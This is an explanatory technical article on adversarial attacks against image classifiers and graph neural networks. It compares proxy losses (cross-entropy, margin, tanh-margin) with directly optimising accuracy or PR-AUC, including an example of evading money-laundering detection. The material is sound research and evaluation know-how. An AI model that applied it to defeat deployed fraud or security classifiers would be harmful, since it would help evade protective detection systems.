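# Black-box adversarial attacks that optimise the true objective instead of a proxy loss

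## What is an attack's true objective, and why is it usually replaced?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers have built such attacks on image classifiers, spam filters, malware detectors and models that process networks of linked documents. The attacker usually wants to lower the model's accuracy. Accuracy is then the attack's true objective, meaning the quantity the attacker wants to change, computed exactly as an evaluator would compute it. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so most attack algorithms optimise a smooth substitute, called a proxy loss or surrogate loss. The alternative is to treat the model as a black box, try many candidate changes, and keep the ones that lower accuracy itself.

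### An altered photograph and an altered citation network

In a well-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). On handwritten digits, the same method gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%, with a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel.

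Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes suffice. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights average $m$ in magnitude. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$.

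The formal definition has two parts. Take an input $x$ with true class $y$, and a classifier that gives a score $f_k(x)$ to each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. An altered input $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The prediction is wrong, and the change stays within a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ determines how the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, as in the panda picture, the budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. With $p=2$, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

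Attacks on graphs need a different kind of budget. CoraML, a standard test case, is a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers joined by 7,981 citation links. The task is to assign each paper to one of seven subfields, which is called node classification because the papers are the graph's nodes and the links are its edges. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a paper using both its own content, here a list of 1,433 word features, and that of its neighbours. Each layer of a typical GNN mixes a node's numbers with those of the nodes it links to, so after two layers a prediction depends on papers up to two links away. An attacker can therefore change a paper's predicted label without changing any of its words.

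The adjacency matrix $A$ records the links. It has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge exists and a 0 where none does. An edge flip changes a 0 to a 1, which adds a link, or a 1 to a 0, which deletes one. If a second matrix $P$ has a 1 for each flip and 0s elsewhere, the attacked graph is $A \oplus P$, where $\oplus$ is the exclusive-or operation. The budget is the number of flips allowed, often given as a percentage of the edges that touch the nodes under attack. For a test set of 281 papers, a tenth of CoraML, a 5% budget is roughly 75 flips, estimated from the average number of links. With a 5% budget, EvA, a genetic algorithm that flips edges (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), cut the accuracy of a common GNN from 81.07% to 52.95%. These attacks leave the trained model unchanged, unlike poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data.

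### What the attacker can see

A classifier produces its answer in stages, and attacks differ in how many stages they need. The last layer outputs one raw number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The predicted label is the class with the largest value. Logits and probabilities are both called "scores".

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's structure and trained parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change for a tiny change in each input value. An attacker with black-box access can only run the model and read its output. Each run on a candidate input is called a query. Score-based attacks read the model's scores, while label-only attacks (also called decision-based) read only the predicted class. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) sorted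 20 black-box attacks by the access they need and traced how attacks came to require less. The 2014 attack on the panda needed the entire model, whereas SurFree, a label-only attack from around the end of 2020, could produce an adversarial image with 500 queries or fewer.

### Why accuracy gives no direction

Accuracy is an average of yes-or-no answers. Write $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for the indicator function, which is 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For $n$ inputs with true classes $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$,

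$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is one minus accuracy.

The margin measures how safely the model gets an input right, and it helps show what goes wrong with gradients. It is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Here are four invented inputs to a two-class model, with margins in logits. The slopes are the rates at which each loss rises as the margin falls.

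| Input | Margin | 0-1 loss | Slope of 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy | Slope of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| D | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Three of the four predictions are right, so accuracy is 75%. If the attacker lowers all four margins by the same amount $t$, accuracy stays at 75% until $t$ passes 0.1, when C fails and accuracy drops to 50%. It drops to 25% when $t$ passes 0.5, and to zero when $t$ passes 2. Accuracy is therefore a step function of $t$, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the drops, where the slope is undefined. A gradient method that starts at $t=0$ finds a slope of zero and doesn't move, even though lowering the margins by just over 0.1 would make C fail.

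Cross-entropy, the usual replacement, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. It rises smoothly as that probability falls, so it has a slope everywhere, as the last column shows. Goodfellow and his co-authors' fast gradient sign method takes one step up this slope. It computes the gradient of the training cost with respect to the input, which needs only one backward pass through the network, and moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The other common replacement is the margin itself, which an attacker tries to make as negative as possible.

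Attackers took cross-entropy from training, where there is a good argument for it. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, because the true class has a probability of at most one half whenever the prediction is wrong. Minimising cross-entropy in training therefore lowers an upper bound on the error. An attacker maximises it instead, but Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error. There is already a hint of this problem in the table, where cross-entropy has its steepest slope at D, which the model gets wrong anyway.

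### Substituting the loss, the domain and the model

An attack that replaces accuracy with cross-entropy or a margin substitutes the loss. It may also make two other substitutions, which are best treated separately because each can fail on its own.

One concerns the domain, the set of changes the attack searches. An edge either exists or doesn't, but following a gradient requires values in between. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced PRBCD (Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent), the leading gradient-based attack on graph edges. PRBCD lets every entry of the flip matrix $P$ take any value between 0 and 1, and treats that value as the probability of flipping the edge. It follows the gradient through these fractional graphs, then uses the probabilities to draw a random set of whole flips. It works this way because there are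 too many combinations of flips to try them all; CoraML alone has about 3.9 million pairs of papers that could be linked or not. But during the search, the attack measures its progress on graphs with fractional edges, such as 0.3 of a citation, and the model is never evaluated on such graphs. This hardly matters for photographs, since a pixel value already has 256 levels and rounding changes it very little.

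The remaining substitution replaces the target model with another. In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients queries it for labels, trains a copy on them (Mahmood and Rathbun call this a "synthetic model"), attacks the copy with white-box methods, and hopes that the resulting examples also fool the target. Similarly, when a defence puts a non-differentiable processing step in front of a classifier, evaluators sometimes attack the classifier without that step and then use the resulting examples against the defended model. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that success then depends heavily on how similar the two models are, so a defended model may resist the transferred examples and still have many adversarial examples of its own.

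A search needs none of the three. It proposes a set of whole edge flips, runs the real model on the resulting graph, and counts the mistakes. EvA works this way when it attacks many nodes at once.

### Black-box access does not imply the true objective

"Black-box" describes an attack's access to the model, while "optimises the true objective" describes what the attack uses to rank its candidates. Many attacks have one property without the other.

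*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) repaints a random square patch of the image within the budget, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. It uses no gradient, but the margin is still a proxy, and the predicted label is used only to decide when to stop. Most of the other score-based image attacks the paper reviews estimate a gradient from finite differences. They query two nearby inputs and divide the difference in the loss by the distance between them. These attacks could not optimise accuracy, because two nearby queries nearly always give the same accuracy, which makes the estimated slope zero.

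The same goes for evolutionary methods. Dai and colleagues (2018) published a genetic search on graphs as a baseline. It ranked candidates by log-likelihood, which is cross-entropy with the sign changed. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) attacks GNNs that draw on a language model by inserting new nodes into their graphs, without using the attacked model's internals or a copy of the model. It also ranks candidates by a designed score, which combines disruption of nearby predictions with influence over the whole graph.

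Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, had full access to the defended image classifiers they tested and could have used gradients. Their loss was also a margin, but they used a method called SPSA to estimate the direction of change from queries at random points around the image. They did this because some defences make gradients useless without making the model any safer, a problem known as gradient masking (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). SPSA cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

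| Attack | What it reads from the model | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Gradients | Training cost, normally cross-entropy |
| PRBCD (Geisler and colleagues) | Gradients | Tanh-margin, the hyperbolic tangent of the negated margin |
| Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Scores | Margin |
| SPSA attack (Uesato and colleagues) | Logits, though the evaluators held the whole model | Margin |
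| EvA on many nodes (Akhondzadeh and colleagues) | Predicted labels | Accuracy |

Two kinds of people use black-box attacks, for different purposes. An evaluator wants to know the lowest accuracy that any change within the budget could cause. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model. The accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on it, and a stronger attack might lower that bound. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. An evaluator can use any method, so all that matters is which one lowers accuracy most. Geisler and colleagues study white-box attacks for this reason.

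An outsider, such as someone trying to get past a commercial classifier, can only query the model. Mahmood and Rathbun regard this as the more realistic threat. To compute accuracy, the outsider also has to find or guess the true labels of the inputs under attack, which an evaluator already has in the test set.

### One input, or many inputs on one budget

Image attacks normally perturb one picture at a time, each with its own budget. An attack on a whole graph has one budget of edge flips shared across all the nodes. Geisler and colleagues call the first kind local and the second global, and the choice of loss matters far more for global attacks.

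The four inputs from the table show why. Suppose that lowering a margin by some amount costs the same amount of budget. If each input has 0.7 to itself, the attacker pushes every margin down by 0.7, B and C fail, and accuracy falls to 25%. There was nothing to decide. For a single input the margin is even an exact replacement for the 0-1 loss, in a sense that Robey and colleagues prove: find the change within the budget that makes the margin as low as possible, and if the margin is still not negative, no adversarial example exists for that input. (The guarantee holds for the true minimum, and an actual optimiser may get stuck before reaching it.)

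Suppose the attacker now has a budget of 0.7 for all four together. Spending a little over 0.1 on C and a little over 0.5 on B still brings accuracy down to 25%. Spending the whole 0.7 on A leaves A with a margin of 1.3 and accuracy at 75%. If the attacker uses the full budget, the average margin is 0.225 in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the plan that lowers accuracy. Although the proxy was exact for one input, it does not show how to divide a budget among several. Dividing the budget is harder on graphs, because one edge flip can change the margins of many nodes at once, raising some and lowering others.

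Sharing a budget across nodes also helps a search compare candidates. Accuracy over 281 nodes can take 282 different values, so a candidate that causes one more misclassification than its rivals ranks higher. With a single node, accuracy can take only two values, so all unsuccessful sets of flips score the same and a search that ranks them by accuracy is guessing at random. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and return to the tanh-margin when they attack one node at a time.

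## How far can a proxy loss mislead an attack?

On a single input, maximising cross-entropy can produce a change that leaves the predicted label intact when another change of the same size would have altered it. This can happen even at the exact maximum of cross-entropy, so better optimisation doesn't help. Lowering the margin instead solves the problem for one input. When many inputs share one budget, lowering the margin also fails, and attackers have had to design losses specifically for that setting.

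### Cross-entropy at its exact maximum

Raising an upper bound on the 0-1 loss need not raise the loss itself, as Robey and colleagues point out. For cross-entropy, the range of values that fit both a right and a wrong prediction grows with the number of classes. With $K$ classes, a right prediction can have a true-class probability barely above $1/K$, and so a cross-entropy of almost $\log K$ in natural logarithms. A wrong prediction can have a true-class probability just under one half, and so a cross-entropy just over $\log 2$, about 0.69. The range therefore runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 with 1,000.

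Robey and colleagues compare two outputs in their first example. One spreads the probability almost evenly over all the classes, with the true class slightly ahead. The other splits it between the true class and a single rival, with the rival slightly ahead. The even spread has the higher cross-entropy, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks it and misses the adversarial example. This can't happen with only two classes, because cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the true class's logit minus the other's, so raising the cross-entropy always lowers the margin.

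An attacker doesn't get to choose freely between two outputs, though, so the appendix of the paper works through an actual classifier with an actual budget. The classifier takes two numbers and returns three logits:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(-x_2,\;-x_1,\;x_1).$$

The input $(0,-1)$ has logits $(1,0,0)$, and the first class is the true one. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Raising $x_2$ lowers the true class's logit, while changing $x_1$ raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's.

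Suppose the attacker moves sideways by $\eta_1$ and uses the rest of the distance to move up by $\sqrt{0.64-\eta_1^2}$. Maximising cross-entropy then comes down to maximising

$$\log\left(e^{\eta_1}+e^{-\eta_1}\right)+\sqrt{0.64-\eta_1^2}.$$

The slope of this expression is $\tanh\eta_1-\eta_1/\sqrt{0.64-\eta_1^2}$. For positive $\eta_1$, $\tanh\eta_1$ is smaller than $\eta_1$ and the fraction is larger than $\eta_1$, so the slope is negative. By symmetry, the slope is positive for negative $\eta_1$. Any sideways movement therefore lowers cross-entropy, so the maximum is straight up, at $(0,0.8)$.

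| Change | New input | Logits | Predicted class | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Straight up: (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Diagonal: (0.57, 0.57) | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 3 | −0.13 | 0.92 |

The step straight up gives a higher cross-entropy than the diagonal step, but only the diagonal step changes the label. Cross-entropy increases with the sum of the exponentials of the wrong classes' logits, so two wrong classes with logits just below the true class's can contribute more than one with a logit above it. The label changes only if at least one wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's.

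A diagonal step changes the label once its length exceeds $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, while a step straight up must be longer than 1. The same calculation applies at every radius in between, and an evaluator who maximised cross-entropy perfectly would report this input as robust when it isn't.

### An exact restatement for one input

The paper's remedy is to compare the true class with one wrong class at a time. For a wrong class $j$ and a change $\eta$ to the input, define the negative margin

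$$M_j(\eta)=f_j(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta),$$

which is positive when class $j$ outscores the true class. The largest value of $M_j(\eta)$ over all wrong classes and all changes within the budget is the lowest possible margin with its sign reversed, and Proposition 1 is the guarantee that it settles whether an adversarial example exists. The proof is short, because a prediction is wrong exactly when some wrong class outscores the true one. Nothing in this depends on the shape of $f$, whereas a similar earlier theorem covered only linear functions.

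In the three-class example, the largest negative margin is $0.8\sqrt2-1$, or 0.13, and the attacker reaches it on either diagonal.

The maximum score over the wrong classes is not smooth where the top-scoring wrong class changes, so Robey and colleagues split the problem into $K-1$ smooth ones. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), takes each wrong class in turn and follows the gradient of its negative margin for a fixed number of steps, bringing the image back within the perturbation budget after each step. It then keeps the perturbation for the class with the highest negative margin.

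This weakens the general case for black-box search, which usually starts from the fact that accuracy has no useful gradient. That is still true for a single input, but an attacker can instead optimise a differentiable function that reaches its maximum where the true objective does. Someone who has white-box access and gets poor results from cross-entropy should change the loss before giving up gradients. Search still makes sense if the attacker has no gradients or only useless ones, and it may also help if the optimiser gets stuck before reaching the lowest margin.

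On real images, using cross-entropy weakened the attack by a few percentage points. Robey and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited the change to any pixel value to 8/255. They trained four networks with earlier defences and attacked the best saved version of each. Forty steps of projected gradient descent, the standard attack on cross-entropy, left accuracy 2.3 to 3.6 points higher than ten-step BETA did. The comparison somewhat favours BETA, which takes ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes, or 90 in all. On the final saved version of one network, the cross-entropy attack was stronger, leaving accuracy at 39.45% compared with 40.21% for BETA.

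The paper also compares BETA with AutoAttack, a standard evaluation that combines four attacks, including Square Attack, on nine of the top models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. BETA took 30 steps from a single starting point, while AutoAttack's components had 100 iterations and five restarts. BETA was 5.11 times faster on average but slightly weaker on all nine models, leaving accuracy between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher. The paper describes this as matching AutoAttack, which is fair for practical purposes. APGD-T, one of AutoAttack's components, also targets one wrong class at a time. Given the same 30 steps, it equalled BETA on one model and beat it on the other eight by at most 0.13 points. So for single images, the best existing attacks had already largely solved the problem in practice.

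Robey and colleagues still recommend cross-entropy for the defender, arguing that lowering an upper bound is safe. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) shows that this argument has a limit too. In ordinary two-class training, minimising the average of a suitable convex loss, such as the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy), also minimises the error. Once an adversary can move the inputs, no convex loss of the margin guarantees this.

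The difficulty arises at an input where both labels are equally likely. If the classifier gives it a score $\alpha$, whose sign decides the label, the average loss is $\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)$, which any convex $\phi$ minimises at $\alpha=0$. But scores that vary around zero can change sign within the attacker's reach, so the attacker can make the classifier wrong whichever label is correct. A low enough upper bound on the error still proves that the error is low, but the classifier with the lowest bound needn't be the most robust one.

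### What a shared budget requires of a loss

Geisler and colleagues began studying losses because their attacks on large graphs raised cross-entropy without lowering accuracy. In some runs, accuracy fell during the first steps and then recovered almost completely, while cross-entropy rose throughout. They found that on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, the attack used much of its budget on papers that the model already misclassified.

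These runs used a one-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, with directed links and a budget of 1% of the edges. In this setup, each edge flip affects exactly one node, which makes the waste easy to see. The effect was weaker with two or three layers and undirected links, where a flip affects both endpoints and their neighbours.

Geisler and colleagues then asked what a loss would need in order to divide a budget well. Their answer concerns the slope $s$ of the loss at each node, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as the node's true-class logit falls. For a node with margin $m$, their Definition 1 requires

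$$s(m)=0\ \text{ if } m<0,\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(m_0)>s(m_1)\ \text{ if } 0<m_0<m_1.$$

A proxy loss should have no slope for nodes that the model already gets wrong, since the attack gains nothing by misclassifying them again. Among the nodes that the model gets right, the slope should be steepest for those with the smallest margins.

Proposition 1 in their paper shows that these conditions are enough under two simplifying assumptions. First, the attacked nodes are independent, so flips aimed at one do not affect another. Second, the number of flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. Under these assumptions, an attacker causes the most mistakes possible by taking the nodes in order of slope, steepest first, until the budget runs out.

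An exchange argument proves that the greedy plan, which attacks the nodes that need the fewest flips first, is optimal. Every misclassified node counts as one mistake, so if a plan includes one node and leaves out another that needs fewer flips, swapping the two gives the same number of mistakes and uses no more flips. Repeating the swap turns any such plan into the greedy one.

Some evidence supports the assumption that nodes with larger margins take more edge flips to misclassify. For a two-layer GCN on CoraML, a single flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins. Geisler and colleagues also prove a version of the result that requires the number of flips to grow with the margin only on average.

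The independence assumption is harder to accept. They argue that it becomes more plausible as the graph grows and the budget shrinks, which is reasonable, but CoraML is small and each flip can affect many papers. A flip that pushes three papers over the decision boundary does more damage than one that pushes over only the paper nearest to it, and the proposition does not cover such cases. A search that counts mistakes on the whole graph counts all three.

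### Slopes for three nodes

In a two-class problem, a model might give three nodes true-class probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.95. It gets the first wrong, the second barely right and the third comfortably right. Their logit margins are −2.94, 0.20 and 2.94. The table gives the slope of each loss at each node.

| Loss | 0.05 (wrong) | 0.55 (barely right) | 0.95 (comfortably right) |
|---|---|---|---|
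| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Negated margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tanh-margin | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy has a slope of one minus the true-class probability. About two thirds of the total slope therefore falls on the node that is already misclassified, which breaks the first condition of Definition 1. In the worst case, an attack on cross-entropy changes only misclassified nodes, and accuracy doesn't change.

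The Carlini-Wagner loss, in the form that Geisler and colleagues take from earlier graph attacks, is the negated margin capped at zero:

$$\min\bigl(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y,\;0\bigr).$$

The cap removes the slope at misclassified nodes. But the loss still breaks the condition on small margins, because it has the same slope at the other two nodes even though the attacker has to lower one margin by 0.20 and the other by 2.94. An attack can therefore use up its whole budget on confident predictions without changing any of them. In the experiments, attacks with this loss hit correctly classified nodes roughly in proportion to how common their margins were and did not concentrate on nodes near the boundary.

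These slopes are with respect to the logits, but an attack on a graph chooses edges. An edge's gradient also depends on how strongly the edge affects the logit, which varies with factors such as the number of links a node has. The table is therefore a rough guide to where an attack concentrates, and the order in which it flips edges can differ.

### The loss also has to suit the optimiser

Geisler and colleagues' first fix was masked cross-entropy, the average cross-entropy over the nodes that the model currently classifies correctly. With two classes, this loss meets both conditions. They tested it with a greedy attack and with projected gradient descent. The greedy attack computes a gradient for each candidate flip, makes the flips with the largest gradients, and continues from the altered graph. Projected gradient descent adjusts flip probabilities step by step, as PRBCD does, but needs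 more memory.

The paper reports that masked cross-entropy increased the greedy attack's strength by more than 200% on PubMed, although another passage describes accuracy as falling twice as far. It made hardly any difference with projected gradient descent. The results on CoraML show the same contrast between the two attacks. The undefended GCN had an accuracy of 82.7% before the attacks, and the table gives its accuracy after attacks with budgets of 5% and 10% of all edges.

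| Loss | Greedy, 5% | Greedy, 10% | Projected gradient, 5% | Projected gradient, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 72.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3 | 64.1 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| Tanh-margin | 71.7 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

At the 10% budget, masking doubled the greedy attack's damage and slightly reduced that of projected gradient descent. Whether the Carlini-Wagner loss outperformed plain cross-entropy depended on the optimiser. At each budget, the simpler, greedy optimiser with masked cross-entropy produced the lowest accuracy.

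The explanation that Geisler and colleagues offer lies in how projected gradient descent keeps to its budget. If $P_e$ is the probability of flipping edge $e$, each step computes

$$P_e\;\leftarrow\;\text{clip}\bigl(P_e+\alpha g_e-c\bigr),$$

where $g_e$ is the gradient for that flip, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. The optimiser subtracts the same amount $c$ from every flip, so that the probabilities add up to no more than the budget. In effect, the flips compete.

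Suppose that a node becomes misclassified when a certain flip's probability passes 0.50, and that the optimiser has pushed it to 0.60. Masked cross-entropy now has zero gradient at this node, so nothing pushes the flip's probability up, but it still falls by $c$ at every step. If $c$ is, say, 0.02, the probability is back at 0.50 after five steps and the model classifies the node correctly again. The gradient then returns and pushes the probability up, and the cycle repeats. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same flaw, and in one run with it, accuracy oscillated around 70% from about the 25th step onwards. The greedy attack avoids the problem because it rarely undoes a flip.

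A condition that is right for the goal was therefore wrong for the optimiser. Definition 2 relaxes it. The loss must now level off as a node becomes confidently misclassified, so that lost nodes can't absorb the budget. Its slope must be steepest near the boundary on both sides and must not vanish on either side, so that a newly misclassified node keeps moving to a safe distance. The tanh-margin loss satisfies both requirements:

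$$\tanh\bigl(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\bigr)=\tanh(-m).$$

The slope of the tanh-margin loss has magnitude $1-\tanh^2 m$, which is 1 at the boundary and falls symmetrically on either side. The loss runs from −1 to 1, so $(1+\tanh(-m))/2$ runs from 0 to 1 and is a smoothed version of the 0-1 loss. Summing this smoothed version over all nodes gives a softened count of mistakes. For the three nodes above, the terms are 0.997, 0.40 and 0.003, so the softened count is 1.40, while the true count is 1. Lowering the middle node's margin from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the softened count to about 1.45 but changes no label. The tanh-margin loss is much closer to accuracy than cross-entropy is, but an attack can still increase it without causing a mistake. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later measured how much such gaps weaken a genetic algorithm.

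Replacing cross-entropy with the tanh-margin increased the drop in accuracy from 10.7 to 16.5 percentage points for projected gradient descent with a 10% budget on CoraML. An evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would have missed about a third of the drop that the same optimiser could cause.

The tanh-margin isn't always the best choice. On arXiv, a graph of about 169,000 papers, a loss that is steepest at confidently classified nodes gave a slightly stronger attack for budgets above 7.5%. Geisler and colleagues suspect that an attacker with a large budget does better to target the difficult nodes first, since the easy ones will be misclassified anyway.

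Their tests on defended models showed a bigger reversal. They computed attacks on the undefended GCN and applied the altered graphs to three networks that combine neighbours' values with a median-like operation instead of the usual sum. At a 25% budget, graphs made with cross-entropy and projected gradient descent left accuracy 3.2 to 4.7 points lower than graphs made with the tanh-margin. One possible reason is that the tanh-margin directs the attack at the undefended model's boundary, and the defended models have different boundaries. If so, a loss that fits one model closely may be a worse choice for attacks that must transfer to another.

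### An accuracy proxy used for a ranking metric

The tanh-margin is still in use, including for goals it wasn't designed for. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) use it to attack models that detect money laundering. The graph's nodes are bank accounts and its edges are transactions, so several edges can connect the same two accounts. The model labels each transaction as licit or illicit. The attacker is a launderer who redirects some of the illicit payments to other accounts in the criminal network.

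Accuracy is not very informative here because illicit transactions are so rare, so Heijmans and colleagues measure PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, and recall is the share of illicit transactions that the model flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging changes, so PR-AUC depends only on how the model ranks the transactions by their probability of being illicit.

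The attack maximises the tanh-margin on the illicit transactions, which doesn't quite match PR-AUC. Suppose the model gives an illicit payment a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers it to 0.6, below a group of licit payments at 0.7. PR-AUC falls, although the payment is still classified as illicit at a threshold of 0.5. The tanh-margin has little slope at 0.9 because it mainly rewards pushing predictions across 0.5, and crossing that threshold affects PR-AUC only if the ranking changes.

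The attack uses gradients of a proxy loss to generate candidates, then uses the true objective to choose among them. Like PRBCD, on which it builds, it produces probabilities of changes and has to sample discrete changes from them. Heijmans and colleagues sample 50 sets of redirected payments, run the model on each and keep the set with the lowest PR-AUC.

On realistic simulated banking data, this attack lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth when the launderer redirected half of the illicit payments. With budgets of 5% or less, the fall stayed below 5%. A baseline redirected the same number of payments at random and, like the attack, selected on the true objective, keeping the best of 50 sets by PR-AUC. It did much less damage than the attack, which also used gradients of a proxy loss.

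In a second experiment, each account has eleven yes-or-no labels, one for each payment pattern the model has to detect, such as money that returns to its starting point after several transfers. The attacker's budget is now shared across labels as well as nodes. Heijmans and colleagues again optimised a differentiable proxy. Redirecting 10% of the transactions lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%, but the damage was very uneven: detection of five- and six-step cycles fell from near-perfect to below 60%, while two other patterns stayed much closer to their original scores. Some patterns may be more fragile. The attack may also have divided its budget badly among the labels because it optimised a proxy. Distinguishing these explanations would require an attack that optimises the average PR-AUC itself.

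## How can a search improve an objective that has no gradient?

An attack that directly targets accuracy or PR-AUC has to find a direction of improvement without a gradient. It can average the objective over random noise, which produces a smoothed version that does have a gradient, or compare candidates and keep whichever scores better. When a model returns only labels, attackers usually measure the distance to the nearest point where the label changes. None of these methods provides useful information when every candidate gives the same result, so much of their design is meant to avoid that.

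### Turning steps into slopes

Let $f(x)$ be whatever the attacker wants to raise, such as the number of mistakes a model makes on the input $x$. The smoothed version of $f$ is its average over random noise:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\sigma u)\bigr],$$

where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. If $x$ moves a little closer to a region where the model fails, slightly more of the noisy copies land in that region. The average therefore rises gradually, even though the model is simply right or wrong on each copy.

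Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, show how to estimate the slope of such an average from values of $f$ alone. Write $z=x+\sigma u$ for a noisy copy and $\pi(z\mid x)$ for its probability density, a bell curve centred on $x$. The average is then $\int f(z)\,\pi(z\mid x)\,dz$. Since $x$ appears only in the density, the derivative never touches $f$:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\int f(z)\,\nabla_x\pi(z\mid x)\,dz=\int f(z)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(z\mid x)\;\pi(z\mid x)\,dz.$$

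The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the integral back into an average that the attacker can sample. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_x\log\pi(z\mid x)=(z-x)/\sigma^2=u/\sigma$, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i .$$

The estimate is an average of random directions, each weighted by the value of the objective at the point it reaches, so directions that lead to mistakes have more influence on the average.

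Methods that follow this estimate are called natural evolution strategies. The word "natural" refers to a correction for the size of the noise. Without it, a typical step is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so the search overshoots when it has narrowed the noise to locate an optimum precisely. The correction multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for the centre of Gaussian noise means multiplying by $\sigma^2$, so steps shrink along with the noise. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still starts from the same gradient and correction.

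Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used the estimate to attack image classifiers. Their $f$ was the probability of a wrong class chosen in advance, which is a proxy. They drew the random directions in opposite pairs and used the differences $f(x+\sigma u)-f(x-\sigma u)$. Pairing is especially useful when the objective hardly changes. If accuracy is 81% on every noisy copy, the paired differences are all zero, whereas the unpaired estimate is 81 times an average of random directions, which is pure noise.

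### How far away a jump can be

The simplest objective without a useful gradient is a single step, with $f(x)=0$ below zero and $f(x)=1$ above it. From a starting point $x$ that is $k\sigma$ below the step, a noisy copy $x+\sigma u$ crosses it only if $u>k$. The slope of the smoothed objective is therefore $\varphi(k)/\sigma$, where $\varphi(k)=e^{-k^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $k$.

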